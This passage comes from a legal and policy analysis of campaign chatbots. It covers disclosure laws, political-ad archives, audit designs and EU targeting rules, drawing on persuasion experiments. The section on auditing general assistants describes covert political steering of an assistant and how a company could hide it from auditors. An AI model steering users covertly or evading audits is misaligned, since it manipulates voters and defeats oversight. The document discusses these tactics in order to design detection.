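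In August 2025 Judge Mendez made the block permanent. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections, punished only content that harmed candidates or confidence in the vote, and treated candidates more leniently than satirists. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, but the law failed because the state had not shown that milder remedies, such as fact-checking, public education and replies from other speakers, wouldn't work.

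That month the judge also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove such fakes. The Persuasion Lab's *Almost Every First-Generation State AI Law Has Failed. Here's the Autopsy*, on the website of the institute that represented Kohls, explains that the judge based this ruling on Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and did not decide the First Amendment question. A campaign whose own bot writes the messages would have a much weaker claim to that protection.

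Neither ruling dealt with AB 2355 or with chatbots, and a trial judge's decisions don't bind other courts. A disclosure rule for campaign bots would differ from AB 2839 in ways that favour the state. It would apply to organisations trying to win votes, not to comedians, and a one-sentence disclosure would take up a much smaller share of a chat than Kohls's label took up of a video. The milder remedies are also less promising for chatbots, because a fact-checker or rival candidate never sees what Smith's bot told one voter on her phone, whereas thousands of people could see and answer Kohls's video.

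Whether each disclosure requirement would survive in court depends largely on a standard that Mendez took from *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a Supreme Court case about notices that California required in pregnancy centres. The state had to show that a required notice was neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Disclaimers are the most likely to survive, because in *Citizens United* the Supreme Court upheld them for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election, even those without express advocacy.

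An identity disclosure is hardly a burden, because it left persuasion unchanged in the July experiment. The state would have more trouble justifying it, because the same experiment suggests that most people already know they are talking to a machine. During the debate on AB 410, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that requiring disclosure from all bots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, would serve no significant interest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine wherever they might reasonably be mistaken. That reply is persuasive for a bot that passes as a volunteer, but much less so for one that introduces itself as a virtual assistant.

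Intent disclosure faces the most serious objection. Suppose a tenants' union sets up a bot to argue for rent control, using accurate claims and arguments taken entirely from the union's own policy papers. The state makes the union open each conversation with a warning that, on the best available evidence, halves how far the bot shifts people's views and lowers their opinion of the union. A landlords' association that sends paid human canvassers to the same homes, with a script also written to persuade, doesn't have to give any warning. The evidence that the disclosure works is also evidence of how heavily it burdens lawful political speech. Silver, who favours disclosure, described an AI disclaimer as an intermediary between the campaign and the voter.

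It is hard to argue that the words of the union's bot aren't the union's own speech. The Assembly committee defended AB 410 by citing Justice Barrett's doubt in *Moody* about whether the First Amendment protects decisions left to an AI. But that doubt is weakest when a person has told the bot what to argue for, which is the only case where an intent disclosure would apply. The committee conceded that some bots might follow a person's message closely enough to involve that person's rights.

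The state's best answer is that the warning contains only facts about the speaker's own instructions. It doesn't make the union repeat a government opinion or stop it from making any argument. If people are less persuaded once they know the purpose, they may be withholding trust that depended on their not knowing it. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about sponsors' names in *Citizens United*. But the July experiment can't distinguish justified caution from a general dislike of being told that someone wants to change your mind. A court might also ask why the state exempts human canvassers, and the state would have to show that bots are different, perhaps by citing the experiments in which AI out-persuaded trained debaters.

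A disclosure rule is more likely to succeed if it doesn't require campaigns to reveal most of the chatbot's instructions. Making a campaign show every voter the full system prompt would be like making its canvassers hand over their manual at the door, including the advice on which of the opponent's weaknesses to raise. One sentence naming the sponsor and the goal gives the voter enough information to be on her guard.

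New Mexico has tried to keep its disclosure law enforceable by limiting whom it covers. The law requires political advertisements to state who paid for them and to disclose any deceptive AI-made media. In July 2025 the state's attorney general advised that applying these rules to satire and parody was unconstitutional. Under *Resolution No. 2026-12*, adopted on 21 August 2026, the New Mexico State Ethics Commission will not enforce them against any advertisement that isn't a campaign, coordinated or independent expenditure. It may still enforce both duties against advertisements paid for to support or oppose a candidate or ballot question, once that spending passes $1,000.

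A rule for chatbots could use the same boundary. It would cover texting bots run by Smith or a super PAC, and exempt a comedian's bot that imitates Smith. It would work poorly for an AI company that steers its own assistant, because the company spends so little. At the generation costs assumed earlier, a company would have to add about 1.4 million favourable remarks about Smith to spend $1,000.

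## Archives and audits: keeping a record of conversations that are never repeated

A public archive of political advertisements informs people who never saw the ads, which a disclosure on the ad itself cannot do. Suppose Smith's committee runs an online ad in one county promising to keep the hospital open, and another in the next county promising to cut hospital spending. With an archive, her opponent can find and answer both ads, a journalist can compare them, and a regulator can check their cost against the committee's spending report. If a chatbot makes the same two promises in private chats, only the campaign can compare them.

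### What archives hold today

The European Commission launched a pilot of an EU-wide repository of online political advertisements on 12 October 2026. According to the Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the repository will collect the contents of the TTPA's transparency notices in one public portal. The Commission has not announced when the first full version will open.

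The repository has gaps even for ordinary campaigning. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, points out that platforms don't have to send paid influencers' posts to the repository. In its monitoring report on Hungary, Liberties adds that, as of January 2026, the government had not appointed any authority to enforce the TTPA (Liberties).

Canada's registry covers only paid advertisements on large platforms, so a chatbot on a party's own website leaves no entry.

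### Washington State's case against Meta

Washington State has the most demanding rules of the three. Anyone who sells political advertising there, from a print shop to Facebook, must keep records of it for five years and show them to any member of the public who asks. Since 2018 online platforms have also had to record which audiences an advertisement targeted and reached, and how many times people saw it. Platforms that answer requests by email must do so within two business days.

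Meta received a $200,000 penalty in December 2018 for incomplete answers and then announced that it would stop accepting election advertisements in Washington state. Some still appeared, and three people made 12 requests for records about them. Meta runs a free public Ad Library, but it gives prices and audience sizes only as ranges and omits the exact audience an advertiser targeted. A trial court counted 822 violations, one for each advertisement in each request, imposed the maximum of $10,000 for each, and tripled the total because Meta had broken the law intentionally. With legal costs, the judgment came to $35.2 million. The fine is probably the largest campaign finance penalty in American history, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026).

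In *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the Washington Supreme Court upheld Meta's liability, but its nine justices split into three groups of three. One group applied exacting scrutiny and found that the law served voters' interest in knowing who was trying to influence them. A second group reached the same result under a looser test. The third would have sent the case back for more evidence on how heavily the law burdens Meta. The fine stood because there was no majority for changing it.

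Meta argued that almost nobody used the law. The lead opinion answered that a journalist or academic who makes one request may pass the information on to many readers. Meta also called compliance a heavy burden but did not quantify it. The state's expert estimated that adding a Washington section to the Ad Library would cost about $200,000.

In October a state judge paused an order requiring Meta's full compliance, pending the company's appeal, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on 13 November, Meta asks the US Supreme Court to hear the case.

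### The Maryland ruling

Meta's best precedent comes from Maryland, which passed its own law in 2018 after Russian interference in the 2016 election. Websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors had to publish the buyer and price of each political advertisement. They also had to keep a copy of the advertisement and details of its audience for state inspectors. The Washington Post and other newspapers sued.

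In *The Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, upheld an order blocking the law for those newspapers. It held that both duties, including the duty to keep records for inspectors, forced publishers to speak. It also found that the law did not fit its purpose, because most of the Russian activity had been unpaid social media posts. The judges worried that websites would drop political advertising to avoid the paperwork. Google had already done so in Maryland, according to *Maryland Disclosure Requirements for Online Political Ads Violates the First Amendment* (2019), on Eric Goldman's blog.

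The Fourth Circuit declined to discuss social media and limited its ruling to the newspapers that sued. The Washington lead opinion relied on that limit. Meta still argues that the two decisions conflict, which would give the Supreme Court a reason to take the case.

Both cases concern companies that sell space for other people's messages. A record-keeping law for campaign chatbots would mostly bind the campaigns themselves. That makes it easier to defend, because a platform can give up political advertising with little loss, but a candidate who wants votes will keep talking to voters. An AI company that sold campaigns paid answers would be in Meta's position, and its easiest response would be to refuse the business, as OpenAI already does.

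In its *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026), Meta cites the June ruling on party spending to argue that only preventing the exchange of money for political favours can justify burdens on political speech. This argument threatens every kind of archive, because few of the details in an advertising archive serve that purpose. It is hard to reconcile with *Citizens United*, which upheld disclosure because it helps voters judge who is speaking. If the Supreme Court accepted it anyway, a state could no longer defend a chatbot archive as a way of informing voters.

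### Why a conversation doesn't fit the archive

Ad archives work because one file represents what thousands of people saw. Washington requires a copy of the advertisement and a count of its audience. A chatbot conversation reaches one voter, and the next voter's conversation will be different.

A firm that runs a texting bot for a Washington campaign may already face this problem, because the state's definition covers anyone who sells "the service of communicating messages" through paid digital communications. Suppose the bot has held 6,000 conversations and a stranger asks to see them. If each conversation is an advertisement, the firm must either hand over what 6,000 voters wrote about their politics or risk a fine of up to $60 million, before any tripling. A court would probably avoid that result by treating only the opening text as the advertisement. But the opening text usually just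 invites questions, so the record would leave out the persuasion that follows.

Privacy is the harder problem. Unlike a copy of a television advertisement, a chatbot transcript includes the voter's words as well as the sponsor's. She may have mentioned how she voted last time, what she thinks of immigrants, or which illness makes her worry about the hospital. Publishing transcripts would expose the people archives are supposed to help.

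### One million chats, four kinds of record

Suppose Smith is running for president, and her committee's bot holds one million conversations in the 60 days before the election, each about 800 words long and mostly written by the bot. The plain text would be easy to store, at about five gigabytes, but reading it all would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

Suppose the bot sometimes promises free dental care, which Smith has never proposed. The table shows how likely each of four ways of keeping a record is to catch the promise if the bot made it in 1,000 conversations, and if it made it in only 10. The published sample contains 1 percent of all conversations. The regulator holds 1,000 test conversations, in which its testers ask the same mix of questions as real voters.

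| Design | Records kept | What the public sees | Promise made in 1,000 chats | Promise made in 10 chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts, held privately | 1,000,000 chats | Nothing | Caught if someone searches for it | Caught if someone searches for it |
| Published random sample, identities removed | 10,000 chats | 10,000 chats | Almost certainly in the sample | 10% chance |
| Filed instructions and model version | Up to 60 versions, if the committee changes them daily | Nothing, or the instructions | Missed, unless the instructions ask for it | Missed, unless the instructions ask for it |
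| Regulator's test conversations | 1,000 test chats | The results | 63% chance | 1% chance |

#### Full transcripts, held privately

The committee would keep every conversation for a fixed period, and the regulator could demand them when it had a reason. Only this design can settle a dispute about what the bot told a particular voter. If someone complained about the dental promise, a search for "dental" would show how often the bot had made it.

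Requiring campaigns to keep chatbot transcripts carries the largest privacy risk. A campaign may keep them anyway because they are valuable, but a legal duty would stop it from deleting them. A hacker could then steal a million people's political views, with their phone numbers attached. Officials appointed by the winning side could search the transcripts for the losing side's supporters. The law could reduce both risks by requiring campaigns to store phone numbers separately and delete everything after, say, a year.

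A dishonest committee could edit its log before handing it over. To detect this, the regulator could require the committee to file a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the conversations, but it also would not detect any that the committee left out from the start.

In the United States, a law requiring these archives could be challenged over voters' rights as much as the campaign's. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors, even though the state was meant to keep them confidential. The Washington lead opinion distinguished *Bonta* because that case concerned donors' privacy. A law that gave officials routine access to voters' conversations would invite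 comparison with *Bonta*. It would be safer to leave the transcripts with the campaign and allow searches only after a specific complaint.

#### A published sample

A public sample is the closest substitute for an ad archive. Smith's opponent could read 10,000 real conversations and answer the arguments in them, and a journalist could check whether the bot described her tax plan differently to rich and poor voters. One person could read all of them in about 15 weeks. The sample would almost certainly reveal anything the bot does often, but would probably miss a rare mistake.

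A conversation can identify a voter even after names and phone numbers are removed. If a woman writes that she is a retired nurse in a small town, that her husband is waiting for a hip operation and that she has secretly stopped supporting his party, her neighbours may recognise her. Publishing only the bot's half could still reveal these details, because a persuasive bot refers back to what the voter said. Someone would have to edit each conversation before release, and voters would probably be less frank if they knew strangers might read their words.

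If the committee chooses the sample, it will publish its best conversations. The regulator would therefore have to pick conversations at random from a complete list after they have taken place, which depends on the committee keeping honest transcripts.

Requiring campaigns to publish a sample of their chatbots' conversations with voters is the option most exposed to a First Amendment challenge, because it would force campaigns to publish material, as Maryland forced its newspapers to. A state would have an easier case against a campaign than Maryland had against newspapers, but the voters in the sample could object too, since they never agreed to have their conversations made public.

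Publishing counts would be easier than publishing conversations. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September and reported that about 0.01 percent were requests for a voting recommendation, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Smith's committee could report how many of its conversations concerned health care and how many criticised her opponent. Counts would protect voters' privacy far better than edited transcripts, but nobody outside the committee could check them.

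#### The filed instructions

Lin accepts that individual chatbot replies don't suit a public registry and proposes a lighter record for Canada. During regulated periods, sponsors would have to keep basic details of where the bot operates and which AI service it uses. They would also keep a written "instruction set" covering what the bot may promote or oppose, which claims and topics are off limits, and when it must pass a conversation to someone else. Elections Canada or the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the election law, could ask for it.

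This record contains no voter information, and a small campaign could produce it in an afternoon. A regulator could use it to see whether a false claim came from the campaign or from the model. If the instructions forbade promises that Smith had not made, the dental promise was probably the model's error. If they told the bot to promise whatever the voter wanted, the committee's instructions probably caused it.

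However, Lin's instruction set is a description, which could differ from what the bot receives. A sponsor could write that the bot "explains our health policy" while the system prompt instructs it to find out what frightens the voter and keep bringing it up. The record would be much stronger if it included the exact system prompt, the documents the bot draws on and the model version, with the date and time of every change. Sixty daily versions would fit in one small file. Without the dates, a committee could use an aggressive prompt on the last weekend of the campaign and file a mild one on Monday.

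Nobody outside a committee can verify its filing if the committee runs a downloaded model on its own computers. If the committee rents a model, the AI company could confirm the model version and perhaps the prompt. Even an honest filing may not be enough to recreate an old conversation, because AI companies update and retire their models.

The constitutional risk is moderate and depends on who sees the file. A public filing would reveal Smith's strategy to her opponent. A confidential filing that the regulator opens only when it has a reason, as Lin proposes, would burden her much less.

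#### The regulator's own test conversations

Officials could instead pose as voters and talk to the bot. They wouldn't collect any real voters' data, and the campaign wouldn't have to record or publish anything, so it would have little to challenge in court. It might still object that officials were monitoring its speech, particularly if they tested one party's bot more than another's.

Tests work better on a website chatbot than on a texting bot. Anyone can open Smith's website, but her texting bot writes only to people on her list, and a campaign could leave the regulator's numbers off that list. The bot also has data about the people on the list, such as their age or party registration, and may argue differently with a stranger. A regulator could avoid both problems by asking real voters to volunteer their conversations, much as television ratings companies recruit viewers.

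Testing is the only one of the four designs that works on a sponsor who ignores the law. An anonymous group that runs a downloaded model won't keep transcripts for the regulator or file the model's instructions. But if a voter reports the number that texted her, an official may be able to text that number and see what arguments the chatbot makes.

The best combination for a campaign's bot would be a dated log of its instructions, private transcripts kept for a short period, and regular tests. If the bot promised a tester free dental care, the tester could check the log for an instruction to do so, then ask the committee to search its transcripts for that promise only. The regulator would not need to read through a million conversations, and the public would learn the result without seeing what any voter wrote.

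### Auditing a general assistant

Keeping every transcript makes no sense for a general assistant, because nearly all of its conversations have nothing to do with politics. Velez and colleagues, who ran the eight-week experiment on covert steering, suggest that outsiders regularly ask the assistant the same questions instead. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the assistant writes, so outsiders could notice when its answers become more political. The Dutch and Brazilian tests used a similar method, but mostly to find out which parties and candidates assistants name, not to detect changes over time.

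The experiment gives a sense of how many questions that would take. The steered assistant raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations. If an ordinary assistant does so in 1 percent, auditors would need about 580 everyday conversations before the change and 580 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if they asked only about jobs and money, but they would have to guess the right subject. A general attempt to push users to the left or right would be easier to find because it would affect answers on many topics.

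The researchers also took real conversations from before the experiment, ran them again under the steering instruction and counted how often the assistant would have brought up basic income. An auditor with access to a company's current and earlier instructions could similarly run one set of test conversations under both versions to see what the change did, without waiting for it to reach the public.

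A company determined to hide its steering could steer only users with a long history, whom a new test account doesn't resemble. It could also steer from the day it launched a model, leaving auditors no earlier version to compare. They would then have to compare the model with rival assistants, which differ for innocent reasons too. Since a measured bias doesn't prove purpose under American law, an audit would be most useful as evidence to justify asking for the model's instructions.

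## Limits on targeting when the voter supplies the data

Unlike disclosure and record-keeping rules, limits on targeting restrict how a campaign may use what it knows about a voter. Legislators designed these limits for advertisers who gather data about people and then choose an audience. But a voter who talks with a chatbot supplies the data herself, often in the message the chatbot is answering.

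### Articles 18 and 19 of the TTPA

The strictest limits in force are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), the TTPA. Article 18 covers online political advertising that uses personal data to decide who gets a message or to increase its reach. It applies even to a party that runs its own chatbot and so needs no label. Using personal data in this way is lawful only under three conditions:

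- The organisation responsible for the data collected them from the person they describe.
- That person gave explicit consent to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The organisation does no profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or health.

Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally lets people consent to the use of their sensitive data, but the TTPA's preamble rules out that exception for profiling used to target political ads. A party can't avoid asking for consent by using opinions that someone has posted publicly.

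Article 18 also bars anyone from targeting a person whom they know with reasonable certainty to be at least a year below voting age, which in the Netherlands means anyone under 17. A party doesn't have to check ages, but if a girl tells its chatbot that she is 15, the party knows her age and may not target her.

Parties and non-profits may write to members, former members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, as long as they rely only on subscription data and don't use it to select among them. Article 19 requires anyone who targets political ads to publish a targeting policy, keep records and assess the risks every year. They must also tell each recipient which groups they targeted, which kinds of data they used and whether they used an AI system to do the targeting.

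US federal campaign finance law has no equivalent. Smith's committee may buy a commercial file on every voter in the district, use software to predict how each will vote, and have its bot contact the most promising ones. The nearest federal rule bars anyone from using donors' names taken from FEC reports to solicit contributions or for commercial purposes.

### Choosing the voter and adapting to her

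A campaign can tailor its persuasion before a conversation or during it. In contact targeting, the campaign uses a data file to choose whom to contact, as Defend Our Courts did when it texted undecided voters in Wisconsin. With in-conversation tailoring, the bot adapts to what the voter has just written. A campaign can also combine the two by giving the bot the voter's file, so that the bot brings up hospitals with a retired nurse before she mentions them.

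Article 18 plainly covers contact targeting. The TTPA defines targeting techniques as ways of using personal data to address an advertisement only to particular people or to exclude them. A party that messages people on a list bought from a data broker breaks Article 18's first condition, because it didn't collect the data from them.

The first condition is easier to meet when a bot tailors its messages during a chat. A voter who types her views to a party's bot has given them directly to the party, so the party has collected them from the "data subject", the law's term for the person the data describe. The bot's inferences about her probably fail the condition, because the preamble distinguishes between data collected directly from people and data that an organisation observes or infers. For example, the bot might infer from her questions about waiting times and night-shift pay that she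 is a nurse who leans left, though she stated neither her job nor her politics.

Whether replying to her counts as targeting is harder to decide. Read literally, the definition covers the reply, because it goes only to her and software processes her words to write it. The newsletter exemption gives this reading some support, since a sender loses the exemption by using personal data to select recipients "and the messages they receive".

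The better reading is that an ordinary reply isn't targeting, because the voter asked a question and the party didn't pick her out. The preamble describes targeting as addressing or excluding people, "usually with tailored content", which implies that tailoring accompanies the choice of audience. The literal reading would also have odd results. Suppose a voter writes, "I've always voted Green, but what would you do about rent?" She has revealed a political opinion, and if taking it into account were profiling, the bot would have to ignore it even if she wanted it considered. Article 19 would also require the party to explain its targeting with every reply, including how many people received the message, even though each reply goes to only one person.

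The answer changes if the bot uses the voter's messages to score how likely she is to switch parties, then picks the argument that works best on people with that score. This is profiling based on political opinions, and an authority would have good grounds to call it targeting. Proving it would be difficult, because a language model may make a similar judgement without producing a score that an inspector could find.

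The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, is preparing guidelines on these articles. In its discussion paper for a March event, EDPB (2026), the board asked how the market separates "permissible personalisation" from prohibited profiling. None of the paper's eight questions mentioned chatbots. The EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026) records that participants found the distinction unclear. They also disagreed about contextual advertising, which would include a party's paid link chosen to match a user's question about rent.

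The GDPR applies whether or not a chatbot's reply counts as targeting. It bars organisations from processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies. The exception for political non-profits covers members, former members and people in regular contact with them, but not a stranger who answers a text. Unless national law gives parties more freedom to process such data, a party therefore needs the voter's explicit consent before she reveals her politics to the bot. The safest place to ask is the opening message.

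Suppose the Dutch party sends its 40,000 opening messages by WhatsApp. The example uses WhatsApp because Article 18 covers only online advertising, and it is uncertain whether SMS counts. The table covers the case where the bot has the consent it needs under the GDPR.

| What the party does | Lawful under Article 18? |
|---|---|
| Messages people from a list it bought | No, because it didn't collect the data from them |
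| Sends all its newsletter subscribers the same message | Yes, under the exemption |
| Has the bot answer a voter's question about rent | Probably, because an ordinary reply isn't targeting |
| Has the bot score how persuadable she is and choose arguments to match | Probably not |
| Messages her again because the bot marked her as wavering between parties | No, even with her consent |

### What tailoring adds to persuasion

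The largest test of tailoring is the *Science* study of 76,977 responses, in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about only some participants. In the first experiment, the model read the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In the later experiments, the researchers added nine more details, such as age, party and political knowledge. They used the data to train the models, or to train a separate program that picks the most persuasive of several replies. The table compares the average gain from tailoring with the gains from other changes the researchers tested, in points on a 100-point scale.

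| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Using data about the person | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking the most persuasive candidate reply, with openly available models | 2.32 |
| Picking the most persuasive candidate reply, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |

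The amount of information mattered much more for persuasion than tailoring did. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across the conditions. Two strategies that depend on adapting to the listener, drawing out the person's views before arguing and appealing to the person's own moral values, did worse than simply instructing the model to be persuasive.

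Adapting to a voter may still help despite these results, because every model in the comparison was holding a live conversation, and even a model without a file could respond to what the person wrote. The 0.43 points are only what a file adds to a conversation. The advantage of a conversation over a written message includes any gain from adapting, but also the effect of a longer exchange. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues held to human speed and length could still adapt to each message, yet its lead disappeared, which suggests that adapting alone did not produce the lead.

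Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger effect. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these data had 81.2 percent higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without them. Human opponents did no better with the data than without them.

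The 81.2 percent figure compares GPT-4 to people, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has without personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates their effect, and the odds were 48.7 percent higher with them. The original article called that difference statistically significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi et al., 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected range runs from 2.9 percent lower odds to 127.6 percent higher, so the experiment can't establish that the data helped.

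Differences in design could explain a real gap between the two studies. Salvi and colleagues held only 50 debates in each of 12 conditions, and they told GPT-4 to write one or two sentences per stage. That left little room for facts, so the choice of argument may have mattered more. They also assigned each participant a side at random, so what people typed didn't reveal their own views, and GPT-4 may have learned something from the file that it couldn't learn from the debate. In the *Science* study people discussed their own opinions, so a file had less to add. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a campaign's chatbot is closer to the *Science* design, because voters express their own opinions.

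Other research is mixed. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4's targeted messages were no more persuasive than its untargeted ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed that they had not concluded that tailoring can't work, and they expected later experiments to find an advantage. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research suggesting that tailoring needs richer material, such as personality traits or moral values. Speakers at the EDPB's event said that political targeting increasingly relies on traits inferred from people's writing style, and a long chat provides plenty of writing to infer them from.

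### Who gets the message

The *Science* study suggests that choosing whom to talk to matters more than tailoring the conversation. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points, but it moved those who initially disagreed 15.2 points. Finding such people would gain a campaign an extra 5.8 points per conversation, more than ten times the gain from using the file to tailor the conversation. This evidence is indirect, because people who disagree may also be the least likely to answer a text.

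In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions. Opinions shifted mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures rose mostly among people who already did. A campaign that wants to change minds therefore needs a different list from one that wants supporters to vote. The fact-heavy instruction was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at winning signatures, so the small effect of tailoring on opinion doesn't prove a small effect on turnout. The researchers warn against drawing such conclusions without measuring behaviour.

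Limits on targeting therefore probably matter more when a campaign chooses its audience than within a conversation, where targeting has only a weak effect on persuasion. Limits on choosing an audience may matter less as conversations get cheaper, since a campaign that can afford to text every voter has less need to choose. Neither part of the rule limits the number of factual claims, which was the strongest cause of opinion change in the *Science* study.

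### Privacy and equal access to promises

The better case for limits on targeting is that they protect more than opinion. First, they protect privacy, because a chat can reveal far more about a voter than a commercial file does. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some versions remembered earlier chats, and some had a profile drawn from a survey. The kind of personalisation affected how much people disclosed and how open they were to advice. Nobody has repeated the study with politics, but a campaign bot that remembers a voter may change how much she tells it.

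The second is equal access to what candidates promise. According to the TTPA's preamble, targeting fragments public debate and lets campaigns exploit people's vulnerabilities. If Smith's bot tells tenants about her proposed rent cap but never mentions it to landlords, neither group can judge her whole programme. Article 18 stops a party from using bought data to sort tenants from landlords, but it probably doesn't stop the bot from sorting them by what they tell it.

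These protections have led many publishers to cut back or stop political advertising, according to participants at the EDPB's event. They said that tools for obtaining separate consent barely exist and that not running political advertisements was the easiest way to comply. They worried most about the effect on local campaigns. A chatbot could ask for consent in its first message, which a banner advertisement can't easily do.

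### A ban on keeping inferred views

A narrower rule would let a bot use anything a voter says during the chat but bar the campaign from keeping conclusions about her afterwards. The bot could answer a Green voter's question about rent, but the campaign couldn't store "leans Green, worried about rent" beside her phone number. This would protect her privacy and stop the campaign from using those conclusions to target later messages, without making normal conversation unlawful.

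The rule would have to cover the transcripts too, because software could reread them and recreate the label in seconds. The campaign could still keep them for auditors if it were allowed to open them only for a specific complaint, as suggested earlier. The rule would also bar the campaign from selling the data or giving them to an ally, which in the United States can already count as a contribution. This would be slightly less convenient for returning voters, who would have to explain their situation again unless they had agreed to let the bot remember it.

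In the United States, any such limit would have to be reconciled with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law as a restriction on speech. The law had barred drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing without the doctors' consent. Campaigning has stronger protection than drug marketing, so a federal copy of Article 18 would probably fail. A deletion rule for every organisation that runs a chatbot would be easier to defend than one aimed at candidates. It would also avoid the question of how to treat human canvassers, who have long recorded which way a household leans.

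### A bar on contradictory promises

Targeting rules don't prevent a bot from promising one voter that the hospital will stay open and another that hospital spending will be cut. The TTPA doesn't regulate the content of advertisements, so any ban on contradictory promises would have to come from another law.

A law against making conflicting promises to different voters would be hard to apply. Telling a nurse about hospitals and a shopkeeper about business taxes is ordinary campaigning, and a candidate's programme may include both more money for hospitals and lower taxes. An outright contradiction could be the model's error, so a penalty would have to depend on whether the campaign had instructed the bot to make both promises or had ignored the contradiction after learning of it. American courts would also be suspicious of such a law. In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled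 that Kentucky couldn't void a candidate's election over his promise to lower his own salary if he won.

A more workable rule would require the campaign to publish a list of the commitments its bot may make. The nurse, the shopkeeper and Smith's opponent could all read it. The list would reveal much less strategy than the bot's full instructions, because candidates ordinarily want voters to hear their promises. If a tester or a voter caught the bot promising something else, the campaign would have to say publicly whether it stood by the promise. The list wouldn't show which commitments the bot emphasised to which voters, so Smith's bot could still avoid mentioning the rent cap to landlords.
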